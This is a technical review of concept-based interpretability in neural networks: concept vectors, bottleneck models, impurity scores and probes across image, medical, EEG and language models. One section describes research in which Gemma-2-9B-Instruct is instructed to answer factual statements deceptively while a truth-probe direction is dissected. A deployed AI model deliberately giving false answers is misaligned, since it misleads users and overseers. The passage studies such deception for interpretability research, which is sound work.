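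Suppose a model detects tori correctly but also reports an icosphere whenever it detects a torus. On images where the two shapes are independent, the icosphere output predicts tori with an AUROC of 1 when it should be 0.5, and icospheres with 0.5 when it should be 1. The score is $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx0.71$. On images where the shapes always occur together, each true label predicts the other perfectly, so the same model scores 0. The score corrects for correlation in the data, but it can't detect a merger unless the concepts sometimes occur separately in the evaluation images.

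The second measure, the niche impurity score, detects information spread over several outputs. For each concept, it discards the outputs whose correlation with that concept exceeds a threshold and tests how well the remaining outputs predict the concept. It then averages the results over many thresholds. A score of 0.5 means the remaining outputs predict the concept no better than chance.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested both scores on artificial outputs for five concepts. In the pure version, an output was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 slots and used the choice of slot to encode which of the other four concepts were present. Both versions identified every concept perfectly. The oracle score rose from 4.7 percent for the pure outputs to 22.6 percent for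 the impure ones, and the niche score rose from 66.3 to 72.4 percent. Four older measures hardly changed.

Impurities also appeared in trained models. In one version of dSprites, 75 percent of the images had a background colour that matched their class. A bottleneck model trained on these images still predicted the concepts accurately when the colours were removed, but it predicted the classes poorly, even though the concepts fully determine them. Both of its impurity scores were higher than those of a model trained without the colours, which suggests that its concept outputs also encoded the background colour.

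Such hidden information can make it harmful to correct a model's concept outputs by hand. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared a model whose concept outputs had to lie between 0 and 1 with one whose outputs could take any value. The second was slightly more accurate but less pure. Replacing randomly chosen concept outputs with their correct values improved the first model's answers but worsened the second's.

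*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both scores, but other papers have found weaknesses in them. In the models that *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compared, the niche score tended to fall as leakage increased, when it should have risen. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes models, trained on images containing two objects, whose concept outputs depended on the wrong part of the image. Both scores indicated almost no impurity, because they compare outputs with labels and don't measure where in the image the information comes from.

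### Concept whitening

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, builds the separation into the network by replacing one of its normalisation layers. The new layer first transforms the activations so that, over the training data, every axis has a variance of 1 and no two axes are correlated. It then rotates the axes so that images of red objects score high along one axis, images of triangles along another, and so on. A researcher can read each concept from its axis without training a probe.

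This creates a conflict when the concepts themselves are correlated. If one axis matched red perfectly and another matched triangle perfectly, the two axes would be as correlated as the concepts, which whitening rules out. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, as it is when only triangles may be red and all nine permitted pairs are equally common. If we scale both concepts to a variance of 1 and treat them alike, the uncorrelated axis closest to red is

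$$z_{\text{red}} = 1.12\,\text{red} - 0.30\,\text{triangle}.$$

The later layers compute from these axes, so the separation is part of the network. However, the axis called "red" partly encodes the absence of a triangle, so a red square would score higher on it than a red triangle.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that concept whitening performed poorly on their oracle score, with concept outputs at least as impure as those of methods that use no concept labels. The outputs were less impure when the researchers reduced each one to a single number than when they kept the whole map of values over the image.

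### Vectors based on averages

When a network is already trained, researchers can try to improve the concept vector. A linear classifier's weights can point in a misleading direction even when no second concept is involved. Suppose the activations are $(c+n,\;n)$, where $c$ is the concept and $n$ is noise. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point along $(1,-1)$. But adding the concept to an image changes only the first number, so the network stores the concept along $(1,0)$.

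Pahde and colleagues therefore proposed pattern-based vectors. If $a$ is the activation and $q$ is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others, the vector is

$$v=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,q)}{\mathrm{var}(q)}.$$

In the example this gives $(1,0)$, provided the noise is independent of the concept.

With yes-or-no labels, this formula is a difference of means, so it mixes in correlated concepts that a hard-margin classifier can sometimes exclude. Switching to a pattern-based vector can therefore reduce the influence of noise but make the mixing worse.

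The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends computing the vector within one class to prevent this mixing, but does not test that advice separately. It also warns that using a projection along such a vector to remove a confounder shifts every image, including those without the confounder, so it preserves accuracy only if the confounder's direction is roughly at right angles to the features the network needs. A concept that misleads the network about one class may also be good evidence for another, and a single projection removes it for both.

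### Forcing concept vectors apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start from pattern-based vectors and push them towards right angles. They train all the vectors together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term keeps each vector close to its pattern. The rows of $C$ are the concept vectors, scaled to length one, so the entries of $CC^\top$ are their cosine similarities. The second term adds up the squared differences between these entries and those of the identity matrix $I$. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.6 add $2\times0.6^2=0.72$. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms, and a second weight $\beta$ can increase the penalty for chosen pairs.

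For a controlled test, they generated FunnyBirds images in which each type of beak had a 70 percent chance of occurring with one particular tail and a 15 percent chance for each of two others. If the network stored beaks and tails separately, the vector for the first beak should contain $0.70-0.15=0.55$ units of its usual tail. They also used CelebA, which has 40 labelled attributes, and trained VGG16 and ResNet18 networks on each dataset.

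Within 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost exactly at right angles in all four cases, and their average AUROC ended only slightly below its starting value. In a separate test on CelebA, Erogullari and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$. Values between $10^{-4}$ and 1 put the vectors exactly at right angles and gave a slightly higher AUROC than the original vectors, but larger values made the AUROC drop sharply. Among the attributes, the vector for "pale skin" improved the most and the one for "young" lost the most accuracy.

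These results show that the vectors can be perpendicular and still classify well, but a vector that mixes concepts can classify well too. A better test is whether a researcher can use the new vectors to change one concept without disturbing others. Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40 percent of the blonde faces in CelebA and to 0.5 percent of the other faces. They also added a white box to half the images with a timestamp and to 10 percent of those without. A network trained to recognise blonde hair relied on the timestamp, and did poorly when every test image had a timestamp.

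Removing the original timestamp vector helped only slightly on these images and considerably lowered accuracy on clean ones. This may be because removing the vector also removed much of the evidence that the network needed. The rule for averages predicts that the vector contains 0.4 units of box for each unit of timestamp and, if half the faces were blonde, 0.61 units of blonde hair. With the perpendicular vector ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=100$), the network did well on both sets of images.

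This is good evidence that the method recovered a more accurate timestamp direction, but the timestamp and the hair are visually unrelated, so the network may well have stored them almost at right angles. The method assumes this and can't show that it's true. In one of Klein's language models, for example, the directions for service and food overlapped strongly, so perpendicular vectors would misrepresent at least one of the two concepts.

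Making concept vectors perpendicular doesn't guarantee that each represents only one concept, even when the network stores the concepts in perpendicular directions. When only triangles may be red, the pattern-based vectors for red and triangle are $(0.80, 0.60)$ and $(0.32, 0.95)$. Turning both by the same amount until they are perpendicular gives $(0.99, 0.16)$ and $(-0.16, 0.99)$. If the output depends only on triangle, its sensitivity to the red vector falls from 0.60 to 0.16, but the TCAV score for red is still 1. If red and triangle always occur together, the two vectors start out identical, and the penalty can't determine which resulting direction should be called "red".

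In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) argue the opposite, that related concepts should have similar vectors. They used images in which each digit had its own colour, and checked whether each digit's vector was most similar to its colour's vector, and vice versa. This was true of all the concept activation vectors, but of only 87 percent of the vectors from a bottleneck model that represents each concept with many numbers. They count the other 13 percent as failures, whereas Erogullari and colleagues would try to remove the similarity between the digit and colour vectors.

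Similar vectors can help fill in a missing concept label, since you can tell a digit from its colour in this dataset. But a researcher who wants to know whether the network uses colour or shape needs vectors that differ, and digits with the wrong colour to test them on.

### Writing a concept and reading it

Concept vectors can describe how a network encodes a concept in its activations or how to read the concept back out, and these two uses may require different directions. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) calls these the encoding direction and the decoding direction.

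Suppose the network represents red along $(1,0)$ and triangle along $(0.6,0.8)$. The dot product of the activations with $(1,-0.75)$ measures red without interference from triangle, because the dot product of this vector with the triangle direction is $0.6-0.6=0$. But adding the vector to the activations would raise red by 1.56 and lower triangle by 0.94. To test whether the network uses red, a researcher should therefore move the activations along $(1,0)$.

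The method of Doumanoglou and colleagues needs no concept labels. Among other conditions, it requires each concept's reading direction to be perpendicular to the writing directions of all other concepts, but the writing directions don't have to be perpendicular to one another.

They estimate the writing direction with the same covariance formula as for pattern-based vectors, but replace the label with the amount of the concept measured with the reading direction. They use only image patches that contain the concept. If each patch showed either a car or a tree, the presence of one would imply the absence of the other, which would tilt both directions. Among patches that all show a car, how strongly they show it can vary independently of the other concepts.

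To check the method, they generated activations with known directions. The activations had eight dimensions and contained three concepts and two directions of noise. The writing directions were not perpendicular. Each image had two patches with one concept each, and its class depended on which two concepts occurred. The method found all three concepts and matched their writing directions. Its estimates of the amount of each concept, on a scale from 0 to 5, had a typical error of 0.06. Without the condition on reading and writing directions, the error rose to 0.31.

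The concepts in this test excluded each other, so the test does not show what happens when concepts occur together. For red and triangle, using only red objects could help if some were redder than others and the amount of red varied independently of shape. If all the red objects were equally red, there would be no variation in redness from which to estimate the direction. If the reading direction responds to both concepts, the writing direction computed from it will also mix them.

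The method also uses the network's predictions to find directions that matter. It shifts the activations to a point where none of the concept detectors gives a clear result, and favours directions for which the network's prediction also becomes uncertain. In a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, the new directions were more interpretable than those from principal component analysis but had less effect on the network's predictions. The detectors had an average precision of 0.83, compared with 0.25 for principal component analysis, while the average sensitivity of the predictions was 0.59 for the new directions and 0.73 for the principal components. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a direction that mixes several concepts affects more classes.

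### Concepts that nobody labelled

All methods that separate two named concepts need labels for both. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a concept that matters for the task has no label. They call a hidden concept frustrating if its relations to two known concepts contradict the relation between those two. For example, if the hidden concept is negatively correlated with both known concepts, one would expect those two to rise and fall together, but they may instead be negatively correlated with each other.

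In their simulations, the concepts were random numbers with chosen correlations, and the class depended on a weighted sum of known and hidden concepts. A setting of −1 made the hidden concepts reinforce the relations between the known ones, 0 made them independent, and +1 made them frustrate those relations. They used 600 simulated datasets to train bottleneck models on the known concepts, as well as networks without a bottleneck.

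The bottleneck models were least accurate when the hidden concepts were frustrating. They also predicted the known concepts less accurately and distorted the correlations between them. The ordinary networks did about equally well with frustrating and reinforcing concepts ($p=0.13$), so the task itself had not become harder.

Parisini and colleagues derive a formula for the best accuracy that a classifier can reach from the known concepts alone. A simple case shows why correlation matters. Suppose one known and one hidden concept count equally towards the class, the known one has a variance of 1, and so does the part of the hidden one that the known one can't predict. If their covariance is $g$ and there is no other noise, the best accuracy is

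$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan|1+g| .$$

This is 75 percent when the concepts are independent, 81 percent for $g=0.5$ and 65 percent for $g=-0.5$. It rises with a positive covariance because the known concept also provides evidence about the hidden one, and falls with a negative covariance because the hidden concept partly cancels the known one's evidence about the class.

Parisini and colleagues also propose a way to detect frustration without labels for the hidden concept. They compare the bottleneck model's concept directions with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time. Their similarity measure gives more weight to directions that more strongly affect an ordinary network's prediction. It was higher for frustrating concepts, while the same comparison using cosine similarity did not reliably detect them.

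The reason for this success is unclear. If the ordinary network's output depends on a single weighted sum of the activations, the new measure gives every pair of directions a similarity of exactly 1 or −1. The signs then always agree, so the frustration score is zero regardless of the hidden concepts. The best possible predictor in the simulations has this form, so the score must have come from differences between the trained networks and that predictor.

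The remedy is to label the missing concept and train a new model. Parisini and colleagues did this for photographs of gulls and terns and for sarcastic headlines. In both tasks, adding a third concept lowered the frustration between the first two, but the decrease was barely significant ($p=0.0488$). As with loss weighting, the result applies to the new model and doesn't show whether the old one represented the concepts separately.

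## Applying the tests to photographs, medical images and language models

Most of the tests still work on data such as an archive of skin photographs, but their controls are weaker than on synthetic images. Unlike a drawing program, the archive doesn't give a researcher a full set of exact counterfactual pairs, known correlations between concepts, or labels for everything in the image. The researcher therefore has to be more careful about the order in which to run the tests.

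### What is lost without the generator

The archive has only one version of each photograph, so a researcher can't see the same lesion with regular instead of irregular pigment. The researcher can edit the photograph or compare it with similar ones, but in either case something besides the pigment may differ.

Researchers can measure correlations only between concepts that somebody has labelled, and a strong correlation leaves few exceptions to test on. If 98 percent of 1,000 melanoma photographs contain a ruler, only 20 lack one. Accuracy measured on 20 images has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

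People also overlook concepts. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, generated pictures of two kinds of abstract 3D animal and added biases that predicted the kind of animal well enough for a classifier to learn them. Only about half of the participants who inspected the pictures noticed the biases, so looking through an archive is not a reliable way to find out which labels are missing.

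For text, researchers can partly rebuild the generator. An earlier benchmark, CEBaB, used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one concept. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERTy* that these rewrites only approximate what the original process would have produced. They instead define a causal model, in which equations set each concept from the concepts that influence it plus random noise. A language model then turns the concept values into a text, such as a job applicant's CV. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, keep the noise fixed, update every concept that depends on the changed one, and have the language model write the text again without random word choices.

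Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models on datasets they built for disease detection, CV screening and the prediction of workplace violence. Matching, which compares a text with similar texts that differ in the concept being studied, gave the best explanations, but even these left much room for improvement. Some large language models, including GPT-4o, hardly responded when a demographic concept changed.

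These counterfactuals are exact only for the process the researchers defined. If the language model writes in a more confident tone for older applicants, that tone counts as part of the effect of age. The causal model also lets other concepts change with the chosen one, whereas the causal concept effect of Goyal and colleagues holds them fixed.

### Which checks survive, and in what order

The following order puts first the checks that depend on the fewest assumptions.

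1. **Count.** Choose the comparison, such as irregular against regular pigment. Count how often the concept occurs with every other labelled concept in the training, probe and evaluation images.
2. **Edit the input where possible.** This tests use directly and needs no concept vector. A ruler is easy to paste into a photograph. Changing hair colour takes a generative network, which may change other things too.
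3. **Train a probe** on images in which the labelled concepts are balanced, with the same controls as for synthetic images.
4. **Check what the vector responds to.** Retrain it with other negative images and with images from another source. Measure its response to a second concept, as Klein did for language models.
5. **Change the activations** along the vector, and compare the effect with that of random directions.
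6. **Compute explanation scores** such as TCAV, at several layers.

If a vector fails the fourth check, the results of the last two steps can't be interpreted, even if the vector has been repaired. Ramaswamy and colleagues show how badly vectors can fail this check. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one vector on photographs from ADE20k and another on photographs from Pascal, using the same scene classifier. The probes worked reasonably well on both collections, with an average AUROC above 0.85, but the two vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Since the network was the same, the difference must come from the probe images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images and 0.5 percent of the ADE20k images.

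They recommend probe images that resemble the network's training images. Following this literally would also copy the training data's correlations into the probe set. The recommendation is better read as advice to use the same kind of photograph but select the images so that the concepts are balanced.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that an explanation should use only concepts that are easy to learn. In one of their examples, the explanation for "bathroom" consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder for a linear classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network first recognises a toilet and then infers a bathroom. It remains possible, because several unreliable detectors can together give a reliable answer.

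The fifth check also needs controls. After erasing a concept, *MANCE* (2026) trains a new non-linear probe on the edited activations and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. It also probes for a control concept that the erasure should have left intact. Even a clean result doesn't prove that the erased concept has stopped affecting the network's output. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, points out that a visual cue can become almost unreadable to a linear probe and still affect the decision. The network may encode the cue's effects non-linearly, spread them over other units, or have already built them into later computations.

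### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues applied their recommendations to skin cancer, following an earlier study that had used concept vectors from a single layer. That study's images are not public, so they trained a similar classifier by fine-tuning a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise melanoma in the ISIC 2019 collection. It reached an AUROC of 0.91.

The concepts came from another collection, derm7pt, in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks and regular vascular structures (visible blood vessels). They labelled each kind of structure as regular or typical, irregular or atypical, or absent. Nicolson and colleagues themselves labelled rulers, dark corners and dark borders as possible confounders. For each concept, they used 70 images and trained 30 vectors.

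| Concepts | Negative images | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Random | 50 to 65% |
| Clinical | Labelled "absent" | 60 to 75% |
| Confounders | Random | 80 to 90% |

Random negatives are a poor choice if many of them contain the concept, but this can't fully explain the low accuracy. If half the test images are positives and a share $p$ of the random negatives also contain the concept, a perfect detector scores $1-p/2$. It would score 65 percent only if 70 percent of the random negatives contained the concept. The network may not represent these concepts in a form that a linear probe can learn from 70 examples.

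The "absent" negatives raised the accuracy, but vectors with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. The vector for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the two vectors resemble each other because they have the same negative images.

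A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose one direction in the activations encodes whether there are any vascular structures and a perpendicular one encodes whether they are regular. Lesions without the structures lie at $(0,0)$, those with regular ones at $(s,d)$ and those with irregular ones at $(s,-d)$. Measured from the "absent" images, the two concept vectors have a cosine similarity of

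$$\frac{s^2-d^2}{s^2+d^2},$$

which is 0.11 when $s$ is 1.12 times $d$. Both vectors partly mean "has vascular structures". If the negatives are instead a random mixture with a third of each kind, their average lies at $(2s/3,0)$, and the similarity falls to about −0.76.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the vectors do not represent the concepts on their labels. The example suggests a milder conclusion, since each vector correctly points from "absent" to its own concept. But a doctor would ask whether irregularity matters, and to test that, the researcher should train a vector to separate irregular structures from regular ones. In the example, this gives a vector along the second direction alone.

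Nicolson and colleagues decline to interpret either set of TCAV scores for the clinical concepts. The scores looked much the same whichever negatives the researchers used to train the probes, although some of those probes were barely better than guessing. The scores also often agreed across layers, and irregular or atypical structures scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. An auditor who had computed only the scores could easily have reported that the network uses the same features as a dermatologist.

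The probes for the confounders were accurate, but the confounders' scores were mostly inconclusive. For convolutional networks, researchers can map which parts of the image a vector depends on. The map for dark corners was strongest in the corners, as it should be, but the map for dark borders was strongest only at the top. Retraining the vectors on randomly flipped images made them more accurate and more often statistically significant. The retrained vectors gave weak evidence that the network responds to dark corners. Rulers appeared to count towards melanoma at one layer and against it at another, although the probes at the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

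Editing the input could show whether the network uses a concept, which the vectors could not. A researcher can easily blacken the corners of a photograph or paste in a ruler away from the lesion, then measure how the predicted probability changes. Clinical concepts are harder to edit separately, because even the specialised image generator of Rahman and colleagues changed several of them at once.

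### Everyday photographs

Nicolson and colleagues also compared concept vectors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The associations were less clear than in Elements but made intuitive sense. The vector for "field" was most similar to those for "grass" and "earth", and the vector for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge".

Many of the hedge pictures in the probe set showed a path or road next to the hedge, which could be enough to produce the similarity even though hedges do not look like sidewalks. Or the network itself may have learned to associate the two, since its training photographs probably show hedges in similar places. Retraining the vector on hedges in open countryside would help to tell these explanations apart. If the similarity disappeared, that would mean the probe images had caused it.

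### Signal features in models of brain activity

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Clinicians describe these recordings with hand-crafted features, such as the strength of the signal in a frequency band. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tests whether three large pretrained models encode and use 63 of these features. The models had been fine-tuned for five tasks: detecting depression, stress and seizures, and classifying sleep stages and seizure types. This gives $3\times5\times63=945$ combinations of model, task and feature.

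For each combination, the researchers trained a linear probe at every layer and chose the layer where it predicted the feature best. They erased the directions at that layer along which the activations vary together with the feature, ran the rest of the model and measured how much worse it did on its task. They counted a feature as used if the drop was statistically reliable and larger than the drop from erasing random directions.

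| Result | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used | 648 | 68.6% |
| Encoded, but no use detected | 199 | 21.1% |
| Not encoded | 98 | 10.4% |

In 199 of 847 cases (23 percent), the erasure test gave no evidence that the network used a feature it encoded.

The count of 648 may be too high, because the erased directions are the same kind as the average-based vectors discussed earlier, which pick up correlated concepts. Many EEG features are strongly correlated, especially those based on frequency bands, so erasing one also removes part of the others, even though the model may use only one of them. When the researchers kept only one feature from each cluster of near-duplicates within a family, the average effect per family hardly changed. This shows that near-duplicates don't inflate the family averages, but it doesn't show which feature in a cluster the model uses.

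Random directions are also a lenient control, since a random direction usually carries little of the variation in the activations. The researchers also shuffled the feature values among recordings before computing the directions, but a feature didn't have to pass this control to count as used. Some of the largest drops look like general damage to the classifier. Six features tied at a drop of 0.529, which the researchers describe as the point where the metric saturates, so erasing each of them probably broke the classifier in the same way.

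The count may also be too low in places, because the method can't detect use that depends on non-linear information.

Finally, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features that each model used. On average, it recovered 79 percent of the model's advantage over a classifier that received random numbers. The figure was 97 to 101 percent for depression and 45 to 68 percent for stress. These percentages measure how well the features predict the task, not whether the model relies on them. For depression, energies in the standard frequency bands alone reached an AUROC of 0.981, compared with 0.984 to 0.989 for the selected features. For seizure types, the frequency bands did better than the selected features.

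### Correlated features in speech and text models

A probe for grammatical category may succeed by recognising individual words, because many words nearly always belong to one category. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, control for this with an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction and predicts a model's activations from all the labelled features together. They then leave out one group of features, fit the probe again and measure how much the unexplained variance increases.

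Suppose the activations contain red and triangle along perpendicular directions with equal variance, and the two concepts have a correlation of 0.5. Without red, the probe can still predict a quarter of red's variance from triangle, so the explained variance falls by $0.75/2$, or 37.5 percent of the total variance. If the activations contain only triangle, leaving out red doesn't reduce the explained variance, although an ordinary probe would predict red better than chance. If red and triangle always occur together, leaving out either one doesn't reduce the explained variance, so this method can't separate them either.

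Shen and colleagues tested the speech model wav2vec2 on recordings of people reading audiobooks, and the text model BERT on the same material in writing. They used about 230,000 samples for speech and 180,000 for text. In the basic version of wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent. In the encoding probe, however, leaving out speech sounds or acoustic features such as pitch increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker's identity.

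In a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, the last four of the 12 layers contained almost nothing but speaker identity. When speaker identity was left out as an explanation, nearly all the variance in these layers was unexplained. An ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from them to some extent, even though speech sounds accounted for a negligible share of the variance.

Shen and colleagues tested whether grammar adds anything beyond the words themselves in BERT and two versions of wav2vec2. Leaving out the words reduced the explained variance more than leaving out the grammar, but leaving out the grammar always reduced it too. They conclude that the models encode syntax beyond what word identity explains. However, they represented each word by a vector that is the same in every context, so some of the variance credited to grammar may be due to other information about the context.

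They describe the method as observational, so it tests what a network represents rather than what it uses. A feature that explains little of the variance can still have a large effect on the output. In one network studied by Lampinen and colleagues, a feature that explained about 5 percent of the variance fully determined one of the answers.

### Sparse features along a probe's direction

*Decodability is Not Causality* examines what makes up a single probe direction. The researchers gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". The probe was a direction that separates true statements from false ones at layer 20. A sparse autoencoder split the activations at that layer into 16,384 features.

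They ranked the features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though about two would be expected by chance. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from garbled output.

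| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | Not reported |
| Features chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Features with the largest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

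The probe's direction clearly affects the answer, so the model uses what the probe reads. Alignment alone is a poor guide to which parts of the direction carry the effect, because it ignores how active a feature is. Even a feature that points exactly along the probe contributes little if it is rarely active. When the researchers took activation into account, 16 features had almost the same effect as the whole direction, and they also moved the probe's score the most.

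The other rows still show a gap between what the probe reads and what the model uses. The most aligned features moved the probe's score more than three times as much as the features high on both lists, but flipped half as many answers. The difference was smaller, at 8.5 against 12.2 percent, when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

The meaning of the effective features is less clear. In a test with 800 statements, removing the features high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". The features may therefore encode a bias towards answering "True" as much as information about whether the statement is true. The experiment also covers only one model and one layer.

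### Does information become readable before it becomes causal?

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracked readability and causal effect through training in six sizes of the language model Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It covered eight saved versions of each size and four families of tasks. For every combination, Xun trained a linear probe to read the target variable, then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured whether the model's preference for the correct answer changed. As a baseline, Xun added random directions of the same length.

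The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 for every model size from the first saved version, at training step 1,000. The models' own answers improved much later. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training. Adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step. It made the answers worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and helped in one, the largest model at step 8,000. That benefit had disappeared by step 16,000.

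The title says that representations become readable before they become causal, but Xun found no lasting causal effect. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 combinations outside the range that Xun treats as no effect. The measurements were also too coarse for the largest models. No effect exceeded 0.016, while the noise floor was 0.029 for the model with 6.9 billion parameters and 0.033 for the largest. By the study's own rule, effects below the noise floor are unresolved, so even the one positive result is weak evidence. Xun preregistered two hypotheses, about how the onset of control depends on model size and on training time, and reports that both tests were indeterminate. A replication with two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, gave only weak support.

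The early readability also needs to be compared with that of an untrained network, but the grid starts at step 1,000 and doesn't include one. Hermann and Lampinen found that probes could read colour perfectly from networks with random weights, and something similar could explain a near-perfect score so early in training.

The lack of a steering effect also does not show that the models ignored the variable, since reading a concept and writing it may require different directions. Xun acknowledges that the experiment tests whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for writing. The truth direction in Gemma may have had an effect partly because the researchers computed it by predicting the activations from the labels, which is closer to a writing direction. The models, tasks and interventions also differed, so a direct comparison would have to try both kinds of direction in the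 same model.

### Do results from simple shapes carry over?

Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional layers on Elements, whose images contain four flat shapes. There are good reasons to doubt that a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, let alone a language model, behaves the same way. Elements has a few small groups of mutually exclusive concepts, and each image has at most a few dozen possible properties. Their network has more units than concepts, whereas a large model may have to represent many more concepts than it has units.

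Nicolson and colleagues doubt that negative similarities like those between colour vectors will appear in natural images, where concepts rarely divide into such neat groups. They also tested a vision transformer on a version of Elements in which some classes depend on location. Its TCAV scores varied with a concept's location, but considerably less than those of convolutional networks. They describe this result as preliminary.

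Simple images can also make a method look better than it is. The analysis of Elements used layers where probes were at least 90 percent accurate. In the melanoma case, most of the difficulty came from clinical concepts that the probes could barely detect.

On the other hand, contradictory TCAV scores across layers were about as common in the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as in the small network. Schrouff and colleagues came closer to testing photographs when they took publicly available networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on the images of pasted objects. TCAV was as erratic on these images as on the coloured bars, but they reported those scores for the last layer, where values close to 0 or 1 are expected.

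*CoSy* (2024) compares how image classifiers respond to generated and natural pictures of the same 50 classes. Each class's output unit had strongly overlapping activations for the two kinds of picture, with a slightly higher median for the generated ones. This supports using realistic generated images in tests, though the comparison covers only the output units. Because the generated pictures resemble photographs, it also provides little evidence about red triangles on a plain background.

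Defenders of synthetic tests can reply that whoever uses a method must show that it works. If a method reports that colour matters in a network that demonstrably ignores colour, users don't yet have good reason to trust it on photographs, where nobody can check the answer. This reply is convincing when the failure follows from how the method calculates its result. For example, a difference of averages picks up a correlated concept in any kind of data.

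The reply is weaker when the failure depends on what a network has learned, such as a preference for colour over shape. That preference varied between kinds of network even on simple images.

Even where the reply holds, a failure on Elements doesn't show how often a method fails on photographs, where correlations may be weaker but far more numerous. The best method on simple images may not be the best on medical ones. And a method that passes has avoided only the errors that the test could produce. For example, integrated conceptual sensitivity separated relevant from irrelevant colours in the bars, but this is no evidence that it can separate irregular streaks from irregular pigment.

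Researchers can narrow the gap by planting a known concept in real data, as Rane and colleagues did when they added a microscope lens to photographs of skin. The network and nearly all of each image are then realistic, and researchers still know the correct answer for the planted concept. But concepts that are easy to plant tend to be easy to detect. A lens or a ruler resembles the confounders that probes found with 80 to 90 percent accuracy, so success with these planted objects would not show that a method can handle the clinical concepts.
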